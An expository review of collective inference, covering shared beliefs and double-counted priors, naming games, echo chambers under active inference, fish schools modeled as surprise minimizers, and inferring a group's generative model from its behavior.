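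The precisions that two agents give each other must also be equal. Suppose Ann likes to dress as formally as Bob, while Bob likes to dress differently from Ann, with precisions of 0.5 and −0.5. If they take turns choosing, each picks the outfit they prefer 73% of the time. In the long run, the four combinations of outfits are equally common, as they would be if the two ignored each other, so an energy function fitted to these frequencies would be flat. But Ann and Bob tend to go through the combinations in a cycle. When both are formal, Bob changes, Ann follows, Bob changes back, and Ann follows again. They move in this direction 2.7 times as often as in the other, and no energy function can describe that difference. Heins and colleagues note that living systems often circulate in this way, and that unequal precisions between agents could be one form of it.

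Changing the individual model can also break the equivalence. Glauber's rule requires each agent's belief to be a particular S-shaped function of a weighted sum of its neighbors' actions. An agent that has a separate hidden variable for each neighbor, or that allows for its neighbors copying each other, may not have such a belief. An agent that allows for copying would understand its situation better than the agents in the model do, so improving the members' models can disrupt the group's Bayesian inference.

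Finally, the members have to choose their actions at random, with probabilities equal to their beliefs, instead of always acting on the more probable state. This seems inefficient, because Heins and colleagues give each agent a preference for matching z. An agent that is 88% confident that z is up would expect to match it 88% of the time by always going up, but only 79% of the time by choosing at random in this way (0.88² + 0.12²). The group needs the random choices, however, because if all three members always took the better action, their first agreement would last forever and the group would stop sampling.

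The derivation of this behavior from expected free energy is also only approximate. It makes the agent's preference infinitely precise and then rescales the result so that the probability of going up roughly equals the belief. The two can't be equal everywhere. If the rescaled curve has the correct slope at a belief of 50%, an 88% belief produces an 82% chance of going up, and the three agents agree 60% of the time instead of 71%. The equivalence is therefore exact only when agents draw from their beliefs rather than choose by expected free energy.

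Even when all the conditions for this result hold, the group infers but does not act. Heins and colleagues call it a "passive agent" and say that this conflicts with the claim that systems are active inference processes "all the way down". The example shows that active inference by the members, even combined with exact Bayesian inference by the group, is not enough to make the group an active inference agent. It may not refute the broader claim, which is about systems with Markov blankets, because nobody has shown that this group has one. Waade and colleagues call this work the main exception to the lack of models relating a group's generative model to those of its members, but they note that the group has no direct relation to an environment.

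### Sharing beliefs

The magnets reveal their beliefs only through single actions. *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which agents broadcast their whole beliefs, including how confident they are. Each listener adds the others' log-probabilities to its own and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Friston and colleagues show that the resulting shared belief minimizes a joint free energy over the agents.

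This requires the agents to have the same model of whatever they talk about, use the same frame of reference, and attach the same words to the same states. They also must not hear themselves, or they would count their own beliefs twice. They must communicate through sounds or other signals that the listener observes. Passing beliefs directly from one mind to another would remove the Markov blanket between them, which Friston and colleagues say "dissolves the notion of an individual agent".

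In one simulation, three sentinels sat back to back, each able to see about a third of the horizon, while a visitor who might be a friend or a predator circled them. The third sentinel first saw the visitor at the fifth of eight time steps, and without communication it had no precise belief about the visitor's location until then. With communication, it quickly worked out the location from the first sentinel's reports. Communication lowered the sentinels' free energies, except that the first sentinel, which had seen the visitor from the start, had a slightly higher free energy at the third step. In a group like this, the best-placed member has the least to learn from the others, and they can distract it.

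Agents can learn the common language itself. Three agents that started with random vocabularies settled on nearly the same one after about 128 episodes, though they used one word for two of the locations. Communication also helped a novice that had not yet learned to interpret what it saw. Its inferences became as good as those of the experienced sentinels it listened to within about 64 episodes, whereas a novice that couldn't hear them was still confused after 512.

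A problem arises when the agents start with the same prior. Suppose three lookouts each begin with a 10% probability that a fox is nearby, and each independently glimpses something that is four times as likely if there is a fox. Together, the three glimpses should multiply the odds by 64, from 1:9 to 64:9, for a probability of 88%. Each lookout alone reaches odds of 4:9, or 31%. If they then combine these posteriors by adding log-probabilities, they get odds of (4/9)³, or a probability of 8%. This is lower than the 10% they started with, even though all three saw evidence of a fox, because the prior was counted three times.

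The 8% belief minimizes the joint free energy under the rule of federated inference, so a lower joint free energy doesn't guarantee a better posterior for the group. The two methods would have agreed if the prior had been flat. Friston and colleagues say explicitly that their agents take on one another's priors as well as evidence, unlike in ordinary Bayesian updating, and compare this to a "hive mind".

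### How sharing beliefs goes wrong

Agents who exchange beliefs repeatedly have a second problem. Even an agent that can't hear itself can hear its own opinion come back from the others. Suppose two agents each think an idea is 55% likely to be true, and neither gets any further evidence. If each adds the other's log-odds to its own, the log-odds double in every round, and over five rounds their confidence rises to 60%, 69%, 83%, 96% and 99.8%.

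Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, produced this effect in agents searching a network of locations for an object. Two agents started with a slight belief that it was at one of two locations, and their confidence grew even though the modelers kept them from moving to where they could find out more. In another simulation, four agents began with a strong belief in the same wrong location. All of them eventually went there and looked but still believed the object was there, which Çatal and colleagues call self-doubt. Their detectors were 80% reliable, so failing to see the object divides the odds by 4, but if three other agents each report 99% confidence, their messages multiply the odds by about 970,000.

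Their remedy is for agents to share only the likelihood of what they have just observed, not their priors. The receiver can then treat the message as an additional observation. With this rule, both problems disappeared from the simulations, and the three lookouts would correctly arrive at 88%. The rule assumes that the observations are independent given the true state. If all three lookouts had glimpsed the same moving branch, 88% would be much too high.

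When Çatal and colleagues tested all combinations of starting positions and object locations, however, agents who shared likelihoods found the object about as often as those who shared whole beliefs, and both did better than agents who didn't communicate. Double-counting therefore seems to harm the search most when the agents start with the same bias.

### Accepting and rejecting names

The Metropolis–Hastings naming game avoids counting the prior twice without requiring agents to send each other probabilities. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, define it for two agents who look at the same object from different positions. Each forms a private perceptual state z. The speaker draws a name w from its own posterior over names, and the listener either adopts this name or keeps its current one.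 It adopts the new name with probability

min(1, p(z_listener | new name) / p(z_listener | current name)).

So the listener always accepts a name that fits its own perception at least as well as the current one, and sometimes accepts one that fits worse. Once the two have gone through all the objects, the listener updates its model of what the names mean, and they switch roles.

Taniguchi and colleagues prove that the game is a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm for a single model containing both agents. Metropolis–Hastings is a standard method for sampling from a distribution that is hard to calculate. It proposes a change to a variable, here the name, and accepts or rejects it so that, over many steps, each value comes up in proportion to its probability. The names therefore follow the posterior of an observer who can see both agents' perceptions, though neither agent can see the other's.

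Suppose the object is either a cup or a bowl, equally likely at first. The odds of cup to bowl are 6 to 4 from the speaker's position and 2 to 8 from the listener's. Multiplying these gives 12 to 32, so the correct joint probability of "cup" is 27%. In the game, a listener who currently says "bowl" hears "cup" 60% of the time and accepts it with probability 2/8, so it switches in 15% of rounds. A listener who currently says "cup" hears "bowl" 40% of the time and always accepts it. In the long run, the listener says "cup" 0.15/(0.15 + 0.40), or 27%, of the time. Reversing the roles gives the same answer.

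This works because the speaker contributes the prior and its own evidence, while the listener contributes only its own evidence. The prior and each agent's evidence are therefore counted only once, however long the two keep talking.

The proof assumes joint attention, meaning that both agents know they are looking at the same object. It also assumes that the speaker draws names honestly from its posterior, because the acceptance rule protects the pair from poor eyesight but not from a conflict of interest. Suppose the speaker sells cups and says "cup" every time. A listener who says "bowl" still accepts "cup" with probability 1/4, and once it has switched, it never switches back because the speaker never proposes "bowl". The listener ends up always saying "cup".

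With raw images, the agents use neural networks and can no longer sample all their internal variables exactly, so the inference becomes approximate. In experiments with handwritten digits and with photographs of fruit, two agents still came to share names about as well as a system with access to both agents' data. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extended the game to more than two agents, where the inference is also approximate.

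*Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023) points out that if people accept each other's names by this rule, the group as a whole is doing Bayesian inference as it develops symbols. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) calls it an open question whether actual language works this way. We can't tell from the proof, because people could accept names for many other reasons, such as the speaker's status.

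### Popularity as a posterior

In the naming game, the listener has to compare two probabilities. The individual has even less to do in the model from *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning* (Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021). A person choosing among several options first picks one to consider, with a probability proportional to how many people chose it last time. The person then checks only its latest result, and accepts the option with probability η if the result was good or 1 − η if it was bad. If they reject it, they start over.

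The proof applies to a simple environment in which one option gives good results with probability η and all others do so half the time. If the population is infinite and the options start out equally popular, an option's popularity always equals the posterior probability that it is the best, given all results so far. Popularity serves as the prior, as a type's share of the population does in the Bayesian account of natural selection.

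Suppose people choose among three cafés, with η = 0.6. On the first day only A is good, and on the second A and B are good. The popularities go from 33% each to 43%, 29% and 29%, and then to 47%, 32% and 21%. An observer who remembered both days and applied Bayes' rule would assign the cafés these same final probabilities. The customers don't need to remember the first day, because the crowd's choices already reflect it.

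Krafft and colleagues tested the model on a year of data from 57,455 users of eToro, a trading platform where users can automatically copy one another's trades. Good recent performance attracted more new followers to traders who were already popular, as the model predicts. A regression that included this interaction between performance and popularity explained 37% of the variation in new followers, compared with 27% without it. There was less support for the claim about the group. The correlation between popularity and the calculated posterior was only 0.03 across all traders. Among traders with at least one follower, it was 0.17, or 0.43 on a logarithmic scale. Users also seemed to learn too slowly to maximize their returns. The platform let users sort traders by popularity, so it may have encouraged the behavior the model describes.

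The café customers also have a conflict between levels. After the second day, someone who goes to the most popular café has a 47% chance of choosing the best one, while someone who follows the rule has about a 37% chance, since they often end up at B or C. Each customer would therefore do better to follow the majority. But if they all did, every customer would be at A, and popularity would no longer contain any information about B and C. In the basic model, an option that nobody chooses can never recover, because people only consider what others have chosen. Krafft and colleagues therefore describe exploration as a public good. The magnets have a similar conflict, since each could match z more often without the randomness that lets the group sample.

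More sophisticated individuals don't necessarily improve a group's inferences. *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (2024) found that simulated learners who assumed their peers were rational made systematic errors about where noisy messages came from. Human groups did well with simpler ways of signaling and combining information, which the paper calls "surprisingly robust".

### Choosing whom to listen to

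*Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022) lets agents choose whose evidence they receive. In the earlier examples, members had no such control, except when customers chose a café to consider. The agents here belong to a social network and hold beliefs about which of two incompatible ideas is true and about what each neighbor believes. At every step, an agent posts one of two hashtags and reads the latest hashtag of one neighbor it has chosen.

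Active inference agents choose whom to read by how much information they expect to gain. Albarracin and colleagues model what they call epistemic confirmation bias by building in the assumption that like-minded neighbors are more reliable. Their agents therefore expect to learn more from people who agree with them, and prefer to read those people over people who disagree.

A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an agent is 70% confident in the first idea and assumes that a neighbor who shares its view is right 90% of the time, and one who doesn't, 60%. It expects to gain 0.32 nats of information by reading the first neighbor and 0.02 by reading the second, so it reads the first. It finds the hashtag it expected and becomes 95% confident. If it had read the second neighbor and found the opposite hashtag, its confidence would have dropped only to 61%.

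In the simulations, such agents formed echo chambers, and once they were sufficiently certain, it was very hard to change their minds. Agents could also form habits of reading the same neighbors, which made the echo chambers worse. Sharing likelihoods instead of beliefs would not solve this problem, because the agents would still misjudge how reliable the likelihoods are and choose which ones to receive.

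Neither idea is true in this model. Both exist only in the agents' generative models, and the agents can observe only each other's posts. An observer who knew this and read every post would have no reason to favor either idea. Yet the members of an echo chamber are nearly certain of their idea. They predict each other's posts well, so each has low surprise and is doing well by its own measure.

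## Collective motion as surprise minimization by individuals

The agents in an echo chamber keep their surprise low by choosing whom to read, and a fish in a school can do the same by choosing where to swim. The fish broadcasts no beliefs, and the others respond only to where it is and how it moves.

### Flocks as particles

Researchers often model flocks and schools as self-propelled particles, which keep moving forward and turn in response to "social forces" from their neighbors. In a well-known version that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995, each particle turns toward the average heading of the particles near it, with some random error. In other models, an animal turns away from neighbors in a narrow inner zone and toward neighbors in a wider outer one, and in some models it also aligns with those in between. Such rules produce cohesive flocks and "mills", in which the group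 rotates around its own center. But the modeler chooses the widths of the zones and the strengths of the forces, and these need not correspond to anything an animal senses or estimates.

### From prediction errors to social forces

Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, give each simulated fish expectations instead of forces. A fish divides its view into four sectors of 60° each, which leaves a blind region behind it. In each sector, it senses the average distance to its neighbors within 5 units, and how fast that distance is changing. Its generative model for a sector is

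dx/dt = −α(x − η) + noise

y = x + noise, y′ = x′ + noise,

where x is the distance, x′ its rate of change, and y and y′ what the fish senses. According to this model, the distance returns by itself to a set point η, which is 1 unit by default, at a rate α of 0.5 per second. Distances between fish do no such thing, but a fish can make the prediction come true by swimming.

The fish maintains estimates μ and μ′ of the distance and its rate of change. Because all the noise is Gaussian, free energy comes down to squared prediction errors weighted by their precisions. For one sector, the sensory part is

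½ [Γ(y − μ)² + 2Γλ²(y′ − μ′)²].

Γ is the precision the fish attributes to its sense of distance, and λ is how smoothly it believes the noise varies over time. Smoother noise distorts a rate of change less, so a higher λ gives the second error more weight.

Turning does not immediately change how far away the neighbors are, but it does change how fast that distance grows or shrinks. Let v be the fish's heading and d the average of the unit vectors that point from the fish to its neighbors. Swimming toward the neighbors shrinks the distance, so the fish's own contribution to y′ is −v·d, whose derivative with respect to v is −d. Descending the free energy therefore gives

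dv/dt = 2Γλ²(y′ − μ′) d.

This has the form of a social force. Its direction is the same as in the older models, and its strength is a precision-weighted prediction error. The fish turns toward neighbors that recede faster than it expects and away from those that approach faster than it expects. With four sectors, the fish sums four such terms.

The set point affects turning only through μ′. Suppose the neighbors stay 0.6 units away. If the fish's estimates follow its model exactly, it expects the distance to grow by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 units per second. The distance doesn't grow, so the error is −0.2 and the fish turns away. At 1.4 units the error is +0.2, and it turns toward them. This reproduces the zones of repulsion and attraction, with the boundary at the set point η, but only when distances are steady. If the neighbors 0.6 units away were receding at 0.3 units per second, the error would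 be +0.1 and the fish would follow them, even though they were too close. In the simulations, μ′ also moves toward the observed rate, which weakens the forces.

The model has no separate alignment force. Fish still tend to align, because when a neighbor veers off, the distance between them grows and the fish turns to follow. An appendix to the preprint (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) shows how to add explicit alignment. The fish then expects the cosine of the angle between its own heading and its neighbors' headings to be 1. The force turning it toward their average heading is proportional to 1 minus the actual cosine, so it is half as strong at 60° as at 90° and disappears once they swim in parallel.

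### How beliefs about noise shape the school

Heins and colleagues simulated schools of 50 fish with many combinations of Γ and λ, running 500 trials of 15 seconds for each combination. They measured polarization, which is the length of the average heading vector and equals 1 when all the fish swim in the same direction. They also counted how often the school formed a mill.

With the default values of Γ = 1 and λ = 1, the school moved in one direction. Raising either parameter lowered polarization and made milling more likely, over a wider range of values than in an early zone model. Turning strength is proportional to Γλ², so raising λ from 1 to 1.2 makes it 44% stronger. Schools were likely to break up when both parameters were very low or very high, though they also became more polarized again when both were very high. The polarization and milling figures omit most of these breakups because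 Heins and colleagues excluded trials in which a fish was more than 2 units from all others for at least 3 of the last 10 seconds.

Γ and λ describe what the fish believe about noise, which can differ from the actual noise. In the default simulation, sensory noise has a variance of 0.01 for both distance and its rate of change, while the fish assume variances of 1 and 0.5, respectively. A fish with accurate beliefs would turn 50 times as strongly in response to the same error. Heins and colleagues conclude that animals can move collectively without assuming that their senses are highly precise, and that this assumption may even be undesirable.

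Assumed noise also seems to matter more than actual noise in a different model. In *A Mechanistic Model for Collective Motion from Sensorimotor Regularities*, Mengers, Cao and Brock (2026) simulated 250 agents that estimate one another's positions from direction and apparent size, and try to keep a fixed distance apart. When the agents received perfect measurements but still assumed some noise, they formed the same kinds of patterns as they did with noisy measurements.

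### A few informed members

In another experiment, Heins and colleagues placed a target 10 units from a group of 30 fish and let between 5% and 100% of them sense their distance from it. The informed fish expect this distance to shrink at a rate of half its current value per second. At 10 units, that means 5 units per second, but the fish swim at 1, so an informed fish is surprised even when it heads straight for the target. This prediction error pulls it toward the target, while the errors about its neighbors pull it toward or away from them. A trial counted as a success if the group came within 0.25 units of the target in 15 seconds without losing cohesion. This left little time for detours, since the direct route takes almost 10 seconds.

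Groups with a larger share of informed members succeeded more often, as in an earlier force model. For a given share, success also depended on two precisions.

| Precision the fish assign | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| To distances from neighbors | The group tends to split, and only informed fish arrive | Fish attend too much to their neighbors and miss what the informed ones know |
| To distance from the target | Informed fish have little influence on the group's direction | Accuracy falls again, probably because informed fish leave the others behind |

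The explanations in the second row are inferences from the equations, but Heins and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over groups with 15% to 40% informed members, was highest at intermediate values of both precisions. Above these values, more individual confidence makes the group less accurate. There is no single threshold, because the two precisions have to be balanced against each other. Informed fish sense the target correctly, yet more confidence in what they sense can still reduce the group's accuracy.

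The uninformed fish have no target in their generative models, so a school circling in open water with the right spacing is as unsurprising to them as one that has reached the target.

### Learning while swimming

The fish can also learn λ by gradient descent on the same free energy, with steps a hundred times smaller than the steps that update their beliefs. λ falls when distances change erratically, so the fish respond less to each error, and it rises in a calm school, so they respond more.

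To test the effect of learning, Heins and colleagues let 200 schools of 50 fish swim for 100 seconds, then continued each one 50 times with learning and 50 times without. They gave between 1 and 25 fish false prediction errors that imitated an object approaching and moving away. Schools with learning turned more when a single fish received these errors, and their response depended more strongly on how many fish received them.

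Part of this effect may come from a mistake in the learning rule. The rule printed in the preprint settles where the assumed precision of y′ is three times the inverse of the average squared error, but free energy is lowest when the two are equal. The rule keeps a constant from a version in which the fish also sense acceleration. If the simulations used the printed rule, the learning fish overestimated this precision, which made them turn more strongly.

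Greater sensitivity is also not always better for the group. No predator was present in this experiment, so every response was to a false alarm. Whether a school benefits from learning depends on how often real predators appear and how harmful unnecessary turns are, and the simulation includes neither.

### No guarantee for the group

Each fish lowers only its own free energy, and the equations don't ensure that the total across all fish falls or that the group finds anything. Heins and colleagues measured the group's accuracy as outside observers. Their 2024 model doesn't specify a generative model for the group, although Heins later interpreted a school as a single system that makes inferences.

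The fish in these simulations also have little conflict, because they all have the same set point and so any two of them prefer the same distance from each other. Suppose that one fish expects a distance of 1 unit and another expects 3, and that both can see in every direction. If they are 2 units apart and swimming in a line, the first chases the second while the second flees. They swim equally fast, so the distance stays at 2 and both remain surprised. Their headings are identical, so their polarization is 1, the maximum. Measured by polarization alone, this pair is as well coordinated as two fish with compatible expectations.

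Collective order can even depend on one member's mistake. *Emergence and Collapse of Leader–Follower Flocks through Phantom Targets* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2026) models three agents that each predict where the other two will be and move toward the midpoint of those positions. Sometimes an agent nearly stops updating its belief about one partner and pursues a "phantom target", a predicted position far from the partner's real one. It then moves almost straight, and the other two follow. Across 100 trials, such flocks repeatedly formed and dissolved. In 79% of the flocks that qualified for the comparison, the same agent was the leader by all three criteria: being in front, keeping a steady heading and starting the flock.

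If the leader tracked its partner accurately, it would have no phantom to pursue. However, these agents use surprise to adjust their uncertainty rather than to choose their movements, so they are not active inference agents in the same sense as the fish.

### Whether the inference is only a relabeling

A skeptic could accept the derivation and still object that it only renames the forces. The fish turn toward or away from their neighbors, as in the older models, and "precision-weighted prediction error" is a new name for the strength of the turn. Heins and colleagues describe force models as limiting cases of their own model. In the limit where a fish's expectations dominate its beliefs, μ′ is about zero and the turn is 2Γλ²y′d. An observer can then estimate only the product Γλ² from the fish's turns. A fish with Γ = 4 and λ = 1 behaves like one with Γ = 1 and λ = 2, so a single force constant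 could replace the two beliefs about noise.

Heins and colleagues reply that their approach explains where the weights come from and how they change. The pull of the target, for instance, varies with how well the fish predicts the target's distance, whereas the earlier force model used a fixed weight. Learning and turning both follow from the same free energy, while a force model would need a separate assumption to include learning. Outside the limiting case, Γ and λ also affect how the fish's beliefs change, so it could be possible to estimate them separately.

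This reply is reasonable and makes the model testable, but it doesn't show that the model is correct. Mengers and colleagues object that the model's sectors and parameters have "no biological referent", and that it leaves out limits on how fast an animal can turn. Their own parameters, such as field of view and turning speed, are easier to measure, but they haven't yet tested their predictions on animals either.

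Heins and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and propose fitting the model to the movements of real animals. The evidence so far is indirect. Experiments on two species of fish found no explicit alignment force, and Mengers and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sayin and colleagues in which locusts did not align with their neighbors. Both findings fit the model, but they also fit other models that have no explicit alignment force, including those of Mengers and colleagues and of Shinohara and colleagues. *Zebrafish capable of generating future state prediction error show improved active avoidance* links prediction errors to avoidance in individual fish, but it does not address schooling.

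Realistic-looking simulated schools are not strong evidence that individual fish minimize surprise, either. *A Turing Test for Collective Motion* (2015) describes a force model that matched the order and cohesion of real fish schools, and discusses whether such a match is good enough. *Data-Driven Stochastic Modeling of Schooling Fish* (2025) infers forces and random fluctuations directly from recorded movements, without attributing beliefs to the fish.

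A more informative test would be to estimate a fish's parameters while it swims with calm virtual neighbors, and then make those neighbors move erratically. The learning rule predicts that the fish will gradually respond less to each change in distance, and it predicts the size of this decline. A force model with fixed weights predicts no decline, while one with adjustable weights could be fitted to the decline afterward but would not have predicted its size.

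## Recovering a group's generative model from its behavior

To fit a model to a single fish, a modeler looks for parameters that explain how the signals the fish receives relate to its movements. A modeler can treat a whole school the same way, asking which generative model would account for how the group senses and acts, and how that model relates to the members' own models, if they have any. For the magnets, this is known in advance, because a proof shows that the members follow the rule of a Boltzmann machine. Most groups have no such proof, so modelers have to infer the generative model from the group's behavior.

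### A committee at a slot machine

Waade and colleagues took their method from computational psychiatry, where researchers fit models to people's choices in simple tasks. The method works only if it is clear what the group observes and does at each moment, the modeler has at least one suitable model of the group's environment, and different models lead to different behavior.

The task is a three-armed bandit, a slot machine with three levers. One lever produces outcome 1 with probability 0.8, and each of the other two produces it with probability 0.2. Otherwise outcome 2 occurs. In the group, a sensory agent copies the outcome, and 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents see the copy and each vote for a lever. An active agent then picks each lever with a probability equal to that lever's share of the votes. Only the internal agents use active inference, and the modelers set up the Markov blanket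 by hand. Because the group faces the same task as each internal agent, one POMDP can describe both.

The modelers estimated a single parameter, the action precision α. An agent with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = 1 chooses each action with the probability its plans assign to it. The modelers first tested whether they could recover known values of α from simulated behavior. The estimates were accurate for true values up to about 1. For higher values, the estimates were around 2 or 4 regardless of the true value.

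A small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 by 0.62 to 0.38. With a policy precision γ of 16, as in the simulations, it picks the good lever with probability

1 / (1 + 2 exp(−4.70α)),

where 4.70 is 16 × (0.8 − 0.2) × ln(0.62/0.38). This gives 33% at α = 0, 84% at 0.5, 98% at 1 and 99.98% at 2. Beyond that, the agent makes almost no errors from which anyone could estimate α.

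### Four ways to combine votes

Inverting the same formula gives the precision of a single agent that would choose the good lever as often as the committee does. The members' precision averages 0.5 in every row of the table, and the active agent breaks ties at random.

| Committee | Picks the good lever | Precision of an equivalent single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical members, lever drawn in proportion to votes | 84% | 0.50 |
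| Half the members at 0 and half at 1, same rule | 66% | 0.29 |
| 4 identical members, most votes wins | 96% | 0.81 |
| 100 identical members, most votes wins | Almost always | Too high to estimate |
| 70 identical members who prefer outcome 1 and 30 who prefer outcome 2 equally strongly, lever drawn in proportion to votes | 60% | 0.24 |

Waade and colleagues found the same pattern in their four experiments. When all members had the same precision, the group had that precision too. They expected this, since drawing a lever in proportion to the votes amounts to picking one member at random and using its vote.

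When precision varied between members, the group's precision rose with the members' average, but less than proportionally. Waade and colleagues suggest this happened because their procedure produced more values below the average than above it, and because differences between high values have little effect on behavior. The second reason alone explains the shortfall in the table, where the two values are equally far from their average. The committee averages its members' shares of good votes, not their precisions, and raising a member's precision from 0 to 0.5 adds 51 percentage points to its share, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 14.

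*Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) examines a similar difficulty that economists face when they describe a varied population as one noisy chooser. The bandit task hides part of this difficulty because its two bad levers are equally bad, so some value of α always reproduces the committee's choices. Suppose instead that half the members have α = 1 and favor lever A over B by 10 to 1 and B over C by 10 to 1, while the other half vote at random. The committee then picks A, B and C 62%, 21% and 17% of the time. A single agent with these preferences would favor A over B by the same ratio as B over C, whatever its α, but the committee's ratios are 2.9 and 1.2, so no value of α reproduces its choices.

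Majority rule made the group far more decisive than its members, especially in larger groups, because the members' random errors tend to cancel when votes are counted. The group's estimated precision soon reached the range where the method stops working.

### Disagreement that looks like noise

In the last experiment the members had different preferences, and the group's precision fell sharply. In the last row of the table, the 30 dissenters mostly vote for the two levers that usually produce outcome 2, so the committee picks the good lever only 60% of the time. A committee of 100 members who all want outcome 1, but whose precision is only 0.24, would behave the same way. All the members already know the odds, so an outcome never changes their next vote, and even an unlimited record of levers and outcomes could not distinguish the two committees.

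The disagreement shows up as low precision because the modelers assumed that the group preferred outcome 1 as strongly as a typical member in the other experiments. That left α to account for everything else, so the dissenters' votes count as the group's mistakes. If a modeler instead fixed α at 0.5 and estimated the preference, the committee would seem to prefer outcome 1 by only 0.56 to 0.44. It would then look like a group of fairly decisive members who have little preference between the outcomes, which is also wrong.

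Waade and colleagues drew each member's preference at random from a distribution that favored neither outcome, so their larger groups were usually close to evenly split. If the committee above were evenly split, its apparent precision would fall to 0.10.

Changing the task can distinguish the two committees. If the good lever always produced outcome 1 and the others never did, the unanimous but noisy committee would pick the good lever 76% of the time, because its members would have more to gain from choosing well. The divided committee would pick it 68% of the time, and could never exceed 70% however much was at stake. Waade and colleagues note that modelers can design environments for purposes like this.

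They also leave open whether a group's free energy under its own model corresponds to the sum of its members' free energies. It doesn't for these two committees. In the original task, the equivalent single agent has an average surprise of 0.69 nats per round in both cases, but the members' surprises add up to 69.3 nats in the unanimous committee and 71.1 in the divided one, because the dissenters get the outcome they want less often. The members' total therefore can't be calculated from the group's surprise alone.

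Some disagreements can't be explained as noise. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) uses the Condorcet paradox. Suppose three people rank three options as x, y, z; as y, z, x; and as z, x, y. If one of them, drawn at random, decides each choice between two options, the group picks x over y and y over z two-thirds of the time each, but x over z only one-third of the time. A noisy agent with a stable ranking would pick the option it prefers more than half the time, so it would have to rank x above y, y above z, and z above x, which is impossible. A modeler could notice this misfit only by checking how well the model fits. Waade and colleagues used one model structure, which they considered well suited to the task, and did not compare it with others.

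### Fish that slow down in the dark

The members of the slot-machine group have generative models, and the group's model has the same form as theirs. Heins tries to recover a group's model when its members have none. He bases his simulation on an experiment in *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups* (Berdahl, Torney and colleagues, 2013). The experiment used golden shiners, small schooling fish that prefer dark water.

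The researchers put between 1 and 256 fish in a tank and lit it so that a dark area moved around while smaller dark patches moved at random. As Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013) describes, the fish swam faster in brighter water, but without social influence they did not necessarily turn toward the dark. Groups found the dark area and followed it, and did this much better once they were large enough to span a sufficient area. When one side of a school enters darker water, it slows down, and the other side swings around it. In Time's *Smart Fish*, Berdahl compares the school to a Segway with one wheel turning slower than the other.

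The simulated fish follow the same speed rule and steer by their neighbors rather than by the light. Heins proposes that the school as a whole infers the darkness gradient θ, an arrow that points toward darker water and is longer where darkness increases more steeply.

Two fish are enough to show where the evidence comes from. Over a short distance, the darkness at the position x_i of fish i is roughly the local average plus θ·(x_i − x̄), where x̄ is the average position. Let κ be the change in speed per unit of darkness, which is negative because the fish slow down in the dark. Subtracting one fish's speed from the other's removes everything they have in common and leaves

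v_i − v_j ≈ κ θ·(x_i − x_j) + (ε_i − ε_j),

where the ε terms are whatever the straight-line approximation misses.

Suppose κ is −10, one fish is 5 units east of the other, and the eastern fish swims 1 unit per second slower. The darkness then increases eastward by 1/(10 × 5), or 0.02 per unit of distance. This pair doesn't determine the north-south component, so every gradient with an eastward component of 0.02 fits equally well. A third fish can determine it. If that fish is 5 units north of the western fish and swims 0.5 units per second faster than it, the darkness decreases northward by 0.01 per unit, and the gradient points east and somewhat south.

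The same equation gives the uncertainty. If each ε has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the two are independent, the first estimate is 0.02 ± 0.006. Doubling the distance would halve the error if the gradient is uniform. Wide schools therefore have better evidence about a uniform gradient, but the gradient is less likely to be uniform across them.

### Accuracy and overconfidence in larger schools

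For a whole school, Heins draws four overlapping circles, one at the center of the school, one ahead and one on each side. He estimates the gradient in each circle from the speeds of the fish inside it, allowing for the fact that nearby fish have similar errors. He then combines the four estimates in proportion to their precision:

Λ_school = Λ₀ + Σ Λ_p, μ_school = Λ_school⁻¹ Σ Λ_p μ_p.

Here μ_p is the estimate from patch p, Λ_p is the precision of its evidence, and Λ₀ is a weak prior. This is the same kind of addition as in federated inference, but it takes place in Heins's analysis, and the fish broadcast nothing.

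He ran 64 simulations at each of seven group sizes from 4 to 256, and measured accuracy by the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. At the center of the school, the average cosine was 0.97 with 64 fish, equivalent to an error of about 14°, but 0.54 with 256 fish, equivalent to about 57°. A large school covers water in which the gradient points in different directions, so a single direction describes it badly. The estimates for single patches varied less with group size, averaging between 0.76 and 0.96.

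The patches' beliefs are overconfident in larger schools. At 128 fish, the error ratio is 2.98, so a typical error is about 1.7 times what a patch's belief implies. One reason is that the circles overlap, so some fish count as evidence twice. In schools of 64, 41% of the fish Heins used were counted twice. He tested the effect of this double counting by assigning each fish to only one patch.

| Schools of 64 | Overlapping patches | Each fish in one patch |
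|---|---|---|
| Patches: squared error relative to reported variance | 1.84 | 0.91 |
| Patches: how often the 95% region contains the true gradient | 87% | 92% |
| Whole school: squared error relative to reported variance | 16.0 | 10.4 |
| Whole school: how often the 95% region contains the true gradient | 47% | 53% |

Removing the overlap largely solved the problem for patches, though the resulting changes in their shapes and sizes may have contributed. The school's combined belief remained badly overconfident. The formula treats the patches as measuring one gradient, but their true gradients differed considerably from the gradient at the center.

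Calibration depends on the environment as well as the school's size. When the dark area faded over a shorter distance, overconfidence began at 8 fish instead of 32. Making the dark area 4 to 16 times stronger raised the patches' error ratio to between 4 and 68, although the school's estimated direction remained at least roughly correct. Heins had adjusted two of the model's settings to one type of light field and kept them fixed. A belief that is well calibrated only in that type of field might still guide the school in others, but its stated uncertainty would be unreliable.

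### Several models for one behavior

Two explanations fit the same record of behavior in the committee example, and there is a general reason to expect this. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines when a system's states can be read as beliefs. An observer assigns a belief to every state and specifies a model of how the inputs arise. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the system's state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' rule gives.

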